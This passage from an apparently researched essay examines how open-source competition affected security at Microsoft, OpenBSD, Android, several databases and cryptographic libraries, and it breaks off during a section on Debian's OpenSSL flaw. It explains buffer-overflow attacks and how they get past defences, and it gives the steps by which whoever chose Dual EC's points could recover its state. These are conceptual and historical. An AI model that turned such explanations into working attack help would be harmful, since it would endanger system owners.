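Steve Lipner, who ran Microsoft's security response, described what happened next to Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. Microsoft trained about 8,500 people in the last week of January. From 1 February to the end of March, the Windows developers worked only on security. They drew up threat models, lists of what an attacker might want and how they might get it, then reviewed code, attacked their own software and looked for features to switch off. Someone had to sign off on every file in Windows. The teams for SQL Server, Exchange, Office and other products paused in the same way for one or two months each later that year.

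The participants agree that worms were the cause. Lipner said that Code Red and Nimda first led to a short-term programme of tools for customers, and that asking how to get ahead of the next worm led "to a large part" to the Trustworthy Computing email. Howard also started with the worms, but he mentioned that they had led some customers to rethink their use of IIS. Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*, a summary of Microsoft's own oral history, opens with a phone call that woke Lipner at 2 a.m. on 13 July 2001, then describes engineers whom the company bused to its call centre to answer frightened customers.

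Microsoft's employees, like Gates, had little reason to credit a competitor, but the scope of the halt supports their account. Microsoft also stopped work on Office, which no open-source rival seriously threatened in 2002. If Linux and Apache had been the main cause, Microsoft would have had little reason to go beyond its server products. Customers were also angry before the worms. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quotes Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC, who found it surprising that Microsoft was "only now 'hearing'" complaints that users had made loudly for some time.

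Apache most likely contributed by making customers' threat to leave IIS believable. Gartner could tell companies to abandon IIS because a free server that already ran most of the web was available. But paid alternatives also existed, and Gartner named one, so the pressure would have been weaker without Apache but would still have existed.

### What changed in Windows

Windows Server 2003, released that April, was the first version of Windows to go through most of the new process. Unlike its predecessor, it left IIS out of most standard installations. If added, IIS served only static files until an administrator enabled more features. Lipner gave other examples. Services that had run with full control of the machine now ran with limited permissions. Newly shared folders let others read files but not change them, which closed one of Nimda's routes between computers. Windows also began to look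 for shared program files in its own system folder first, so an attacker could no longer plant a fake copy beside a document and have a program load it.

Microsoft's *Advancing Security* claimed that the product had 9 critical and important security bulletins in its first 300 days, down from 40 for Windows 2000. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, reported that the new IIS had one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default. These counts are not independent, because Microsoft decided what deserved a bulletin. It was also paying for studies that compared Windows with Linux in the same period. Still, a fall this large is hard to explain only by how Microsoft counted.

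In October 2003, two months after another worm, Blaster, Microsoft began releasing its patches together on the second Tuesday of each month, as its business customers had requested. Administrators could plan their testing, but a fix that missed one release might wait a month for the next. The change moved Microsoft away from open-source practice, since Linux distributors generally shipped each fix as soon as it was ready.

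In 2004 Microsoft's senior managers made the process compulsory as the Security Development Lifecycle. A product that handled personal data, connected to a network or was supplied to organisations needed a security adviser from the start, a threat model, automated searches of its code, and "fuzzing" (feeding a program damaged input to see whether it breaks). Two to six months before release, a team from outside the product group carried out a final review. Lipner and Howard admitted that it was too early for firm conclusions, and that their view of which steps worked best rested on opinion. Microsoft published the process in 2008, and other companies copied parts of it. As of 2004, no Linux project had imposed a similar process on its contributors.

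### How three protections stop an attack

Open-source developers had more influence on the technical defences inside Windows. Three of these defences deal with buffer overflows, the type of flaw that Code Red exploited. A buffer is a block of memory of fixed size. If a program copies in a long message without checking its length, the excess spills into neighbouring memory. The program keeps a return address nearby, on the part of memory called the stack. This address tells the processor where to continue when the current function ends. In the classic attack, the message contains the attacker's code, and the spill replaces the return address with the location of that code, so the processor runs it when the function ends.

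A stack canary detects the overflow. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, adds instructions that place an unpredictable number between the buffer and the return address. An overflow that reaches the return address will also overwrite the number, so the program checks it before the function ends and shuts down if it has changed. An attacker can still crash the program, and can get past the check by learning its value or by overwriting something useful located before the number.

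Non-executable memory prevents the attacker's code from running. The system marks each region of memory as holding either data or instructions, and the processor will not execute data. The attacker's message is in a data region, so jumping to it only causes an error. He can respond by pointing the return address at code already in the program that does what he wants.

Address randomisation makes it harder for an attacker to find useful code, because the system loads the program's parts at different places in memory each time. If there are *n* equally likely positions, one guess succeeds with probability 1/*n*, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Windows Vista chose among only 256 positions for each program file. An attacker who can trick the program into revealing a single address may not need to guess.

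### Who invented them and who shipped them

Crispin Cowan and his colleagues in Oregon presented StackGuard in January 1998 as a modification of GCC, the main open-source compiler. A small group of anonymous volunteers wrote PaX, a patch for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The table gives the dates of the first open version and the first releases that protected ordinary users by default.

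| Protection | First open version | OpenBSD | Mainstream Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | StackGuard, January 1998 | May 2003 | March 2006 (Fedora Core 5) | April 2003 (Server 2003) |
| Non-executable memory | PaX, October 2000 | May 2003; ordinary PCs, November 2003 | November 2003 (Fedora Core 1); standard kernel, August 2004 | August 2004 (XP Service Pack 2) |
| Address randomisation | PaX, July 2001 | November 2003 | June 2005 (standard kernel) | January 2007 (Vista) |

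Open-source developers invented most of these defenses, but commercial companies also contributed. Sun's closed Solaris offered a non-executable stack as an option in 1997, the same year a Russian programmer known as Solar Designer wrote a similar patch for Linux. IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo developed ProPolice, the improved canary that OpenBSD adopted.

Mainstream Linux was slow to adopt defences its own community had invented. Its users waited eight years for canaries and nearly four for randomisation, which at first left the main program at a fixed address. Ubuntu, one of the most popular versions, began building nearly all its programs to load at random addresses only in October 2016. Some of the delay was technical, because PaX slowed older processors and broke programs that generate code as they run, such as Java. Organisation also mattered, because the kernel, the compiler and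 the distributions belong to different projects. The makers of PaX kept it as a separate patch instead of breaking it into pieces that the kernel's maintainers might accept. The maintainers, in turn, tended to treat security flaws as ordinary bugs.

Microsoft could order the change across a whole product. Lipner said that after the 2002 halt the company built its new server system with the compiler's canary option. That system went on sale a week before the OpenBSD release that had canaries. The standard Linux kernel and Windows XP gained non-executable memory on ordinary PCs in the same month, though few machines yet had a processor that supported the feature, and by default XP applied it only to Microsoft's own core programs.

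The open projects probably influenced Microsoft more through their ideas than through their sales. Lee Holmes, a Microsoft security engineer, listed StackGuard and ProPolice beside Microsoft's own canary as early work by Microsoft and the wider industry. Howard credited Code Red and Nimda with turning the compiler team's attention to automatic defences. But the compiler with the canary option went on sale in February 2002, only seven months after Code Red, so the team had probably started earlier or from published designs. Worms were still a declared target in early 2004, when Microsoft's slides at the Black Hat security conference said one aim of the coming XP service pack was to limit the damage from worms, even on machines without the latest updates.

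### OpenBSD's audit

Theo de Raadt started OpenBSD in 1995 after other developers pushed him out of NetBSD, a free version of Unix. From 1996, a team of roughly six to twelve people read through OpenBSD's source code file by file. When they found a mistake, they searched the rest of the code for the same mistake and fixed every instance, without first asking whether anyone could exploit it. They sometimes removed flaws this way before outsiders recognised the danger.

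The project also switched off most network services in a fresh installation. It long boasted on its website that the default installation had never had a remotely exploitable hole, revising this to one hole in 2002 and two in 2007. The claim is narrow, since a machine that runs almost no services offers little to attack, and it excludes whatever the owner adds. But limiting exposure was the purpose of the design, and Microsoft took the same approach with IIS in 2003.

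OpenBSD could move quickly because one small group controlled the kernel, the standard programs and the tools that built them, and could repair whatever a new protection broke. Few others would accept the loss of speed and compatibility, and OpenBSD has never run more than a tiny fraction of the world's desktops or web servers. It took almost no customers from Microsoft, so it influenced others through its code and example. Its OpenSSH program for logging in to remote machines became standard on Linux, and Microsoft has included it in Windows since 2018. Other ideas spread slowly. In 1998 OpenBSD introduced safer functions for copying text, intended to prevent overflows, but the standard library on most Linux systems added them only in 2023.

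### Android: an open challenger that won

Android is the best test of what happens when an open system takes over a market. Google published its source code under an open licence in 2008, and within about three years Android was outselling every other phone system. Manufacturers were free to change the code and did, so each had to adapt every new version to its own phones. Network operators often ran further tests before customers received it.

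Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015), in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, used data from 20,400 phones and tablets whose owners had installed a research app. They checked each device's software version daily against 11 critical vulnerabilities that affected Android regardless of manufacturer. Between July 2011 and July 2015, on average 87.7 per cent of devices were exposed to at least one. The typical device received 1.26 updates a year. The 87.7 per cent leaves out devices that might have received an unlabelled fix, and exposure does not mean that anyone attacked them. The figure may understate exposure, because the researchers ignored flaws that individual manufacturers had introduced and their sample had newer software than Google's figures showed for Android as a whole. Google paid for part of the work, according to Android Authority's *Study finds 87% of Android devices are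 insecure* (2015).

The researchers also gave each manufacturer a score out of ten:

score = 4*f* + 3*u* + 3 × 2 / (1 + e^*m*)

Here *f* is the share of devices free of known critical flaws, *u* is the share running the newest version the manufacturer has shipped on any device, and *m* is the average number of known flaws the manufacturer has not fixed on any device. For LG, *f* was 0.22, *u* was 0.33 and *m* was 0.62, which gives 0.88 + 0.99 + 2.10 = 3.97, the best score of any manufacturer. Samsung scored 2.75 and Walton, a Bangladeshi brand, scored 0.27. Google's Nexus devices, which got updates directly from Google, scored 5.17 as a group, against 2.70 for all other devices.

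Across Android as a whole, a new version took 350 days to reach half of the devices, and the researchers concluded that manufacturers caused most of the delay. Owners were not the main cause, since half of the devices of a particular model had a new version within 30 days of its appearance on that model. Google also caused delays. A Linux kernel release took an average of 137 days to appear in Android, and an OpenSSL release took 120. As with Chromium, the fixes were public before they reached the products that needed them.

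The open licence made this easier, because it let hundreds of manufacturers sell Android phones without promising to maintain them. It was not the only cause, since Microsoft's closed Windows Mobile also depended on manufacturers and operators for updates. By contrast, Apple made both the iPhone and its software, so it could update every supported phone at once. Buyers also could not easily punish neglect. The researchers compared the market to one for used cars, where only the seller knows which cars are bad.

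In July 2015, the security firm Zimperium announced flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that processes video. On many phones, an attacker who knew the victim's number could send a video message that took over this component before the victim opened the message. The flaws affected roughly 950 million devices. Google had accepted the finder's patches that spring, but almost no phones had them. Randomising where code sits in memory helped less than Google first suggested, because many phones offered only 256 positions for the code the attacker needed, and the video component restarted after each crash. A web page that tried once every five seconds would need about 21 minutes on average to succeed.

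The publicity prompted manufacturers to act after years of neglected updates. In August 2015 Google began monthly updates for Nexus devices with public bulletins, and Samsung and LG promised monthly fixes too. Android soon began showing the date of a phone's latest security patches in its settings, so buyers could see how far behind it was. Google later redesigned Android so that manufacturers had less to adapt, and since 2019 it has been able to update some components through its app store without waiting for manufacturers.

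Support now lasts much longer on some phones. Google has promised seven years of updates since the Pixel 8 in 2023, and Samsung has matched that on its leading models since 2024, though many cheap phones get far less. Since June 2025, European Union rules have required manufacturers that issue operating-system updates to provide them free for at least five years after they stop selling a model, but the wording does not clearly require manufacturers to issue updates. In 2025, Google also began publishing the most urgent fixes each month and holding most others for larger quarterly releases. Its July 2025 bulletin contained no fixes. In December 2025, according to Google, about two in five Android devices ran version 12 or older, for which it had stopped issuing security patches in spring 2025.

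## Did open-source databases raise or lower the standard?

Oracle sold databases mainly to large organisations. In November 2001 its chief executive, Larry Ellison, launched an advertising campaign that called the new Oracle9i "unbreakable". David Litchfield, a co-founder of the British firm Next Generation Security Software, told biplatform.nl that the slogan made him start looking for flaws. By December he had found a buffer overflow in Oracle's application server, the program that connects the database to the web, as The Register (2002) reported. In February he published advisories that also covered the database, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Security Flaws Found in Oracle DB, App Server* (2002). The CERT Coordination Center's warning about these flaws included well-known default passwords and an administration page with no access restrictions, according to InternetNews' *Multiple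 Security Flaws Found in Oracle Servers*.

Litchfield reported a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's closed-source rival to Oracle, and Microsoft released a patch on 24 July 2002. The SQL Slammer worm exploited the same flaw 185 days later, on 25 January 2003. According to Sophos' *SQL Slammer 10 years later* (2013), the worm was only 376 bytes long, so it fitted in a single network message. That message overflowed a buffer on a vulnerable server, took control and sent copies to random addresses without waiting for replies. Bekker (2003), in *SQL Slammer Hits Web Hard*, reported that more than 6,000 machines were sending the worm within 15 minutes and that it infected about 35,000 over the weekend. Panko (2003), in *Slammer*, noted that Microsoft had rated the patch critical, yet the worm reached most vulnerable machines before anyone could react. Microsoft (2003) listed a second target, MSDE,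 a free version of SQL Server that other companies built into their own products. Some MSDE users did not know that they had a database to patch.

Oracle next changed how it released patches. In August 2004, *Oracle Adopts Monthly Patch Cycle* (Singer, 2004) reported that the company would release fixes every month, much as Microsoft already did, and would still send separate alerts for the worst problems. *Oracle Shifts to Quarterly Patch Cycle* (Fonseca, 2004) reported that Oracle switched three months later to a quarterly schedule, starting on 18 January 2005. Its security chief, Mary Ann Davidson, said customers wanted dates they could plan around but not monthly patches, according to iTnews' *Oracle moves to quarterly patches*. A fix that just missed the January release would wait 84 days for the next one, on 12 April. A schedule also doesn't make a vendor write fixes faster. *Researcher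 Bares Oracle Zero-Day Flaw at Black Hat* (Naraine, 2006) reported that in January 2006 Litchfield demonstrated an attack on another Oracle component, using a flaw he had reported three months earlier that still had no patch.

That November, *Which database is more secure?* (Litchfield, 2006) compared Oracle's database with SQL Server by counting flaws that outside researchers had reported and the vendor had fixed. The six-year totals were 233 for Oracle and 59 for Microsoft, according to iTnews' *Microsoft beats Oracle in security showdown*. SQLServerCentral's *NGSSoftware compares Oracle and SQL Server security* reported that Litchfield attributed the difference to Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle. But Litchfield's firm had worked on that programme. Litchfield (2006), in *Re*, quoted Matthew Conover of the security company Symantec asking whether the firm had found bugs in the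 versions it was comparing. A flaw that a hired reviewer reports privately may never enter a public count. A database-security book that O'Reilly carries online calls such comparisons "almost entirely pointless", because researchers examine some databases far more closely than others.

MySQL and PostgreSQL played little part in these events. Davidson credited customers, the monthly plan followed Microsoft's example, and the person who did most to embarrass Oracle was a researcher provoked by its own advertising. Many of MySQL's users ran websites and would never have paid for an Oracle licence, so Oracle had little reason to see MySQL's security as a threat. An open-source database could still be as secure as the best closed one. A reader's comment on OSnews (2006) quotes a press report in which Litchfield ranked PostgreSQL equal with an updated SQL Server 2000 as the most secure database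 on the market, but the ranking seems to have had no effect on Oracle.

### How PostgreSQL handled a serious flaw

Volunteers and employees of many companies develop PostgreSQL, which has no single corporate owner. In 2013 they had to deal with what Berkus (2013), in *Vulnerability handling in the PostgreSQL project*, called one of the worst security holes in the project's history. Berkus belonged to the project's core team, but the account covers critics' views at length.

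PostgreSQL's server program has a switch, "-r", that makes it write its output to a file. Only the program itself was supposed to use this switch, but while tidying the connection code for version 9.0, the developer Tom Lane accidentally let outsiders use it too. Without a password, an attacker could ask to connect to a database whose name began with "-r", and the server would write its error messages to whichever file the rest of the name specified. If the attacker chose one of the database's own files, the server could shut down and fail to restart until someone repaired the file or restored a backup.

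1. On 12 March 2013 two engineers at the Japanese telecoms company NTT reported the flaw to the project's private security list.
2. On 26 March Lane told the developers that a fix was coming on 4 April, without describing the flaw. The PostgreSQL Global Development Group's *Upcoming PostgreSQL Security Release* (2013) gave users the same warning two days later.
3. On 31 March the project closed its main code repository to the public. Volunteers who build the installable packages began work on the new code, and several companies that host databases for customers also received it early.
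4. On 1 April Heroku, the largest of those hosts, announced a sixty-second interruption to update its customers' databases. Users quickly guessed why.
5. On 4 April the project released fixes for every supported version and described the flaw. Within two hours Metasploit, a toolkit for testing attacks, had a check for unpatched servers.

The process took 23 days. An open project had used coordinated disclosure and temporarily hidden its source code, as closed vendors do all the time. Critics mostly objected that some companies got the patch before others. In the pgsql-advocacy mailing list thread *Heroku early upgrade is raising serious questions*, users asked which companies had the patch, how a company could qualify and who decided. Ben Laurie, who worked on Apache and OpenSSL, told Berkus that the public had at least as much right to know as special interests did. Jacob Kaplan-Moss of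 Django, a toolkit for building websites, thought the advance warning only caused anxiety.

Supporters replied that Heroku had a very large number of exposed databases and could find out whether the fix broke anything. Heroku's update also revealed little, because most of its customers could not see the new program files. EngineYard, a host whose customers could see them, agreed to delay its update until a couple of hours before the release. The owner of Schemaverse, a game that invites players to break into its database, deliberately left the database unpatched, and a friendly intruder got in about a day after the release. By 8 April no other user had reported a break-in.

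By default, PostgreSQL accepts connections only from the same machine, which limited the danger by blocking the attack unless a server's owner had changed that setting. The file listing who may log in did not block it, because the server acted on the switch before checking the file. But a scan that Berkus cited found more than 300,000 PostgreSQL servers reachable from the internet, 40 per cent of them at one Polish hosting company.

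### MySQL's accounts and its new owner

MySQL's defaults were less secure. Before version 5.7, released in October 2015, a standard installation could leave root, the administrator's account, without a password. It could also create anonymous accounts and a test database that any user could change. An included script fixed these problems, but the owner had to know to run it. On Linux, the accounts accepted connections only from the same machine, which limited the harm. In January 2005, a worm spread among Windows computers by guessing weak MySQL root passwords.

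Closed databases had similar weaknesses. Oracle had default passwords, and SQL Server let owners leave the administrator password blank, which a worm called Spida exploited in May 2002. But Microsoft's installer required a strong password from SQL Server 2005 onward, ten years before the open-source MySQL caught up.

Sun Microsystems bought MySQL in 2008, and Oracle bought Sun in January 2010. Michael Widenius, a co-founder of MySQL, feared what Oracle would do with it and started MariaDB, a separate version built from the same open-source code.

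In August 2012 a MariaDB developer noticed that MySQL 5.5.27 had the usual bug fixes but no new test cases. A test case is a short script that reproduces a bug, and developers rerun it after every later change to check that the bug has not returned. MariaDB's *Disappearing test cases* cited evidence that Oracle was now putting new tests in an internal folder that it left out of the published source. The public copy of the revision history, which records who changed each line and why, had also stopped updating. Linux distributions and companies that modified MySQL for their own use, such as Facebook, relied on the tests and the revision history.

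Oracle could argue that publishing test cases was a security risk, because a script that reproduces a flaw also shows an attacker how to trigger it, and many owners install patches late. A comment on openlife.cc's *Simon Phipps explains the truth behind the missing test cases* (2012) describes how the MariaDB team had itself kept a serious flaw private until distributions had updates ready. Sergei Golubchik, a MariaDB developer who had worked on MySQL, replied there that this could not explain why Oracle was hiding test cases that people could already see in the public bug tracker. The security argument also doesn't explain why a whole release of ordinary bug fixes came without tests.

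The policy also covered users' own reports. In *My take on privatized MySQL security bugs* (2012), a MySQL user described reporting a way to crash the server, after which Oracle hid the report from everyone else. A later post on Hacklines criticized Oracle for still withholding tests for security bugs, which left outsiders to reconstruct what each fix did. MariaDB had meanwhile published a test for a crash that affected both products. This increased the risk to MySQL users who had not updated, because anyone could use the test to crash their servers.

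MySQL's licence did not change throughout this period. It required other companies that distributed modified versions to share their source code, but it did not bind Oracle, which owned the copyright. It also did not require anyone to publish tests, revision history or explanations of security flaws, so Oracle decided how much outsiders could check. The licence did give dissatisfied users an alternative, because MariaDB could legally keep using the code. Fedora, a Linux distribution, replaced MySQL with MariaDB in 2013, and the proposal for the switch cited the missing tests and uninformative security notices as problems. Oracle kept withholding security tests even after losing distributors.

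### MongoDB and the open door

MongoDB appeared in 2009 as one of the "NoSQL" databases, which store data in looser forms than the tables of Oracle or MySQL. Developers liked it partly because they could install it and start storing data within minutes. It did not require them to create an account.

Early versions of MongoDB accepted connections on all of a computer's network addresses, some of which may be reachable from anywhere on the internet, and did not require a password. If no firewall blocked the connection, a stranger who knew the address could read, change or delete everything in the database. A database that listens only on 127.0.0.1, or "localhost", an address that works only from inside the machine, will answer a website running on the same computer but no one outside it.

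MongoDB received an early warning in *SERVER-792*, a request in its bug tracker to make localhost the default because anyone in the world could connect. In March 2011, McCallum (2011), in *[mongodb] make mongod bind to localhost by default* made the change in Fedora's version of MongoDB by adding one line to the configuration file. Open source let a volunteer protect Fedora's users without the vendor's agreement. Users of the company's Debian package had to wait. A user, Roman Shtylman, reported the same problem there in early 2012, and SecurityWeek reported that the developers took more than two years to fix it.

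In February 2015, Saarland University announced that three students had found 39,890 unprotected MongoDB databases online (*Cybersecurity students from Saarbrücken discover security gaps in 39,890 online databases*, 2015). One of them seemed to hold the addresses and telephone numbers of about eight million customers of a French telecoms company. In July, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, counted nearly 30,000 such databases containing 595 terabytes of data (*It's the Data, Stupid!*, 2015). More than 300 were named "hackedDB", which may mean that intruders had already accessed them.

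Owners were partly to blame. By December the number of exposed MongoDB databases had risen to at least 35,000. Many ran recent versions, and Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* concluded that people were loosening the new, safer default. This was probably only partly true, because according to MongoDB's release notes, only its official packages for the main Linux families had used localhost by default since version 2.6. Anyone who installed it another way still got the old setting, so a recent version could be exposed even if its owner had changed nothing.

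In January 2017 criminals began deleting MongoDB databases and leaving ransom notes in their place. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), they did this without exploiting a software flaw. They searched Shodan for open servers, connected, listed the databases and wiped them, sometimes without copying anything first. The researcher Niall Merrigan counted at least 29,000 erased databases. Rival criminals replaced each other's notes, so victims who paid often paid someone who had never had their data. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) found about 56,000 MongoDB servers in a scan that month and reported that half were being held to ransom, along with 58 per cent of about 18,000 servers running Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, and 10 per cent of about 4,500 running CouchDB, another NoSQL database.

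MongoDB made localhost the default for every kind of installation in version 3.6, released that November, more than six years after Fedora had done so. It still did not require a password. Even so, the number of open servers has fallen a long way. Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible on the internet in January 2026, but only 3,100 without access control, about a tenth of the 2015 figure. Attackers had wiped 1,416 of those. Part of the decline must be due to owners moving to hosted databases, which come with passwords. Bad settings also persist after the vendor corrects them, because people copy them. Morag found 763 ready-made software packages on the sharing site Docker Hub that set MongoDB to listen on all addresses.

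### Redis and Elasticsearch

Redis keeps data in memory for speed, and its developers had assumed that only trusted machines would reach it. In August 2015 the Swiss firm BinaryEdge found 35,330 Redis servers open without a password, according to SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015). Version 3.2, released in May 2016, introduced "protected mode". If a server has no password and its owner has not chosen which network addresses it listens on, Redis answers only programs on the same machine. It sends everyone else an error message explaining how to set it up safely, so owners learn of the problem when they try to connect from another machine. Redis's developers made this change about nine months after the scan, whereas MongoDB's maintainers took years.

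Elasticsearch began accepting only local connections by default in October 2015, but its vendor, Elastic, sold passwords, user permissions and encrypted connections as an add-on. The free version had no built-in way to keep out anyone who could reach it. In March 2019, Amazon and its partners released a free, open-source distribution of Elasticsearch that included security features, and Elastic made its own basic security features free that May. The timing suggests that the open rival forced the change, though leaks from unprotected servers had also been occurring for years. Elastic did not turn security on by default until February 2022.

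| Database | Weak default | Main change by the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| MySQL | Administrator account without a password | October 2015 (version 5.7) |
| Redis | All addresses, no password | May 2016 (version 3.2) |
| MongoDB | All addresses, no password | April 2014 for official Linux packages; November 2017 for all (version 3.6) |
| Elasticsearch | No password; logins cost extra | Free in May 2019; on by default in February 2022 (version 8.0) |

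These products lowered the standard for new databases. By 2015 PostgreSQL had kept its network connections closed by default for over a decade, and Shodan described the defaults of the older databases as "fairly secure". The newcomers abandoned that practice and took years to restore it. There is no sign that the older vendors loosened their defaults in response, and MySQL was tightening its accounts in the same period. Secure defaults did not guarantee a safe server, however. *NoSQL security* (2022) found signs of compromise in 83.3 per cent of the exposed MongoDB databases it examined, and PostgreSQL had the next-worst result despite its closed default. The percentages would fit a sample of only 24 MongoDB databases, so the ranking is weak evidence.

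### Two flaws in late 2025

By 2025 the vendors had better procedures for releasing fixes, but servers long left exposed to the internet made newly found flaws more dangerous. In October Redis fixed RediShell, a flaw about 13 years old that the security firm Wiz had found in the part of the server that runs users' scripts. A malicious script could escape its restrictions and take over the machine, and the flaw received the maximum severity score of ten. An attacker had to log in first, but Wiz estimated that about 60,000 of the 330,000 Redis servers on the internet had no password. The widely used Redis package on Docker Hub turns protected mode off so that other programs can connect easily.

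Attackers could exploit the MongoDB flaw, which researchers called MongoBleed, without logging in. When a program sends the server a compressed message, it also states the message's unpacked length. If that length was too large, the server treated data already in that part of its memory as part of the message, and could send some of it back. Censys' *December 27 Advisory* warned that the leaked memory might contain passwords and that compression was on by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-14847*, the American government's record of the flaw, lists affected versions from 3.6.0, the release that made localhost the default everywhere.

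By MongoDB's own account (2025), its engineers found the flaw on 12 December and had patched all the databases in Atlas, its paid hosting service, by 18 December. The company published the vulnerability on 19 December and posted update instructions on its community forum on 23 December. Beazley Security's *Critical Information Disclosure Vulnerability in MongoDB (CVE-2025-14847)* reported that another firm published technical details on 24 December and that working attack code appeared on 25 December. American and Australian agencies were warning of real attacks by 29 December, according to SiliconANGLE's *US and Australian agencies warn MongoBleed vulnerability in MongoDB* (2025).

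MongoDB gave hosted databases the fix first, as PostgreSQL had in 2013. It had a good reason, since updating its own servers gave attackers nothing to study. But PostgreSQL's volunteers had given early access to several competing hosts, whereas MongoDB was protecting customers of a service it sells. People who ran the free edition themselves had two days, 23 and 24 December, between the forum post and the attack code.

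## What did shared open-source code do for cryptography?

Almost every product that connects to the internet has to encrypt something, but few companies write their own code for it. Most use a shared cryptographic library to generate keys, encrypt data and verify a server's identity. This makes sense because mistakes in cryptographic code are hard to notice, since a program that encrypts badly still produces output that looks scrambled. But, as with Chromium, a mistake in the shared code reaches every product that includes it.

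Most of these libraries support TLS, the protocol that replaced SSL and is used for web addresses beginning with "https". Examples in *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) include OpenSSL, which is open source; BSAFE, which RSA Security licensed to other companies; and SChannel, which is part of Windows.

In the mid-1990s, RSA's cryptography toolkit, BSAFE, had a strong position in the United States. RSA held the American patent on the encryption method of the same name, and American law restricted exports of strong cryptography. Neither applied in Australia, where Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote a free library called SSLeay. RSA hired them in 1998 and built one of its BSAFE products from their code. Other programmers continued the free version as OpenSSL, which Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, dates to December 1998. In 2000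 the patent expired and the American government relaxed its export rules, leaving most companies little reason to pay for a toolkit. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, described OpenSSL as the dominant library on servers.

OpenSSL had thus become the incumbent, and RSA was left with a narrower set of customers. In 2014 RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said the market for its encryption tools had increasingly shrunk to the American government and its suppliers. He was explaining why RSA's BSAFE toolkit had used a suspect random number generator.

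### Dual EC, the default in BSAFE

Cryptographic keys are secure only if the random numbers used to make them are unpredictable. A computer collects a little true randomness from unpredictable events and stretches it with a formula called a pseudorandom number generator. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can predict everything it produces afterwards. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, supplied a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it among four generators in a 2006 standard.

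Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Adding a point P to itself s times gives another point, sP. A computer can do this quickly, but working back from P and sP to s should be impractical. The standard fixes two public points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number s as its state. If x(A) means the first coordinate of a point A, each round does this:

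new s = x(old s × P)

output = x(new s × Q), without its first 16 bits

An outsider who sees the output can't work back to s. Whoever chose the points may be able to:

1. Before publishing the points, the designer picks a secret number d and sets P = dQ. Nobody else can practically find d.
2. The designer sees one output on the network, with 240 of its 256 bits. There are 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and about half match no point on the curve. That leaves roughly 32,000 candidates for the point sQ.
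3. The designer multiplies each candidate by d. For the right one, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
4. The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The next output shows which candidate was right, and the designer can then compute every later number, including those that become secret keys.

When a TLS connection opens, the server sends some random numbers unencrypted and then uses others to make its keys, which gives an attacker a starting point for working out the keys.

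People inside the standards process had doubts early. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who worked on the draft, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He wrote that Q could have been generated so that nobody had such a key, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea". In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door, without accusing anyone of putting it there. BSAFE kept Dual EC as its default for another six years, until September 2013, when newspapers reported on documents Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA.

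That December, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters, in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, that the NSA had arranged a $10 million contract with RSA. The Lincoln Daily News version added that the contract made Dual EC the default, and that former employees said no technologist raised an alarm because business managers had handled the deal. According to Computerworld New Zealand, the sum was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue in the previous year. RSA denied having made a secret contract to include a "known flawed" generator, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA Spying*, and said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when it trusted the NSA. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, called this an "artfully worded quasi-denial". The denial is consistent with RSA having been paid to use a generator it did not yet know was flawed, but that would not explain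 why RSA kept it after 2007.

Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, tested whether the back door worked in practice by replacing the official points in four products with points whose d they knew. On a small computing cluster, the attack took at most 0.04 minutes against BSAFE's C version and 64 minutes against its Java version. Attacking Windows took between one and three hours, though Windows did not use Dual EC by default. The number of people at risk is less clear. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* reports that fewer than 1 per cent of servers showed signs of the Java version, and the researchers could not detect the C version from outside.

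OpenSSL also included Dual EC, with the same points, but a missing line stopped the generator whenever a program tried to use it in the normal way. Hundreds of official certification tests had missed the bug. Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation told users that the bug showed nobody had been using Dual EC. Checkoway and colleagues were slightly more cautious, because somebody might have fixed the bug privately. With the bug fixed, they could break OpenSSL in seconds if they knew the extra data it mixed in, such as the exact time, and in 83 minutes or more if they had to guess.

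Marquess also explained that the code was there because a paying sponsor had asked for everything in the NIST standard. Marquess knew that Dual EC had a dubious reputation, and asked the testing laboratory whether the project could use other points. The laboratory said that a certified product had to use the official ones. Both vendors had taken money to include the generator, but only RSA made it the default.

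The Dual EC standard and the 2007 warning about its flaw were both public, so closed code did not hide the problem. RSA's dependence on one kind of customer better explains why it chose Dual EC, and OpenSSL's success had contributed to that dependence. When a free rival takes the ordinary customers, the closed vendor can have less to gain from pleasing them, much as the economic model of Jaisingh and colleagues predicts. OpenSSL may therefore have indirectly lowered RSA's security standards. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from a chairman defending his company, and because certification does not fully explain the choice, since the standard offered three other generators.

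### Debian's missing randomness

The flaw in Debian, a Linux distribution, began with a user's complaint in 2006. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory mistakes, kept giving warnings about OpenSSL's random number generator. OpenSSL derives its random numbers from a pool of unpredictable data. Its developers had also chosen to add the contents of unused memory to the pool, which was harmless but set off the warnings.

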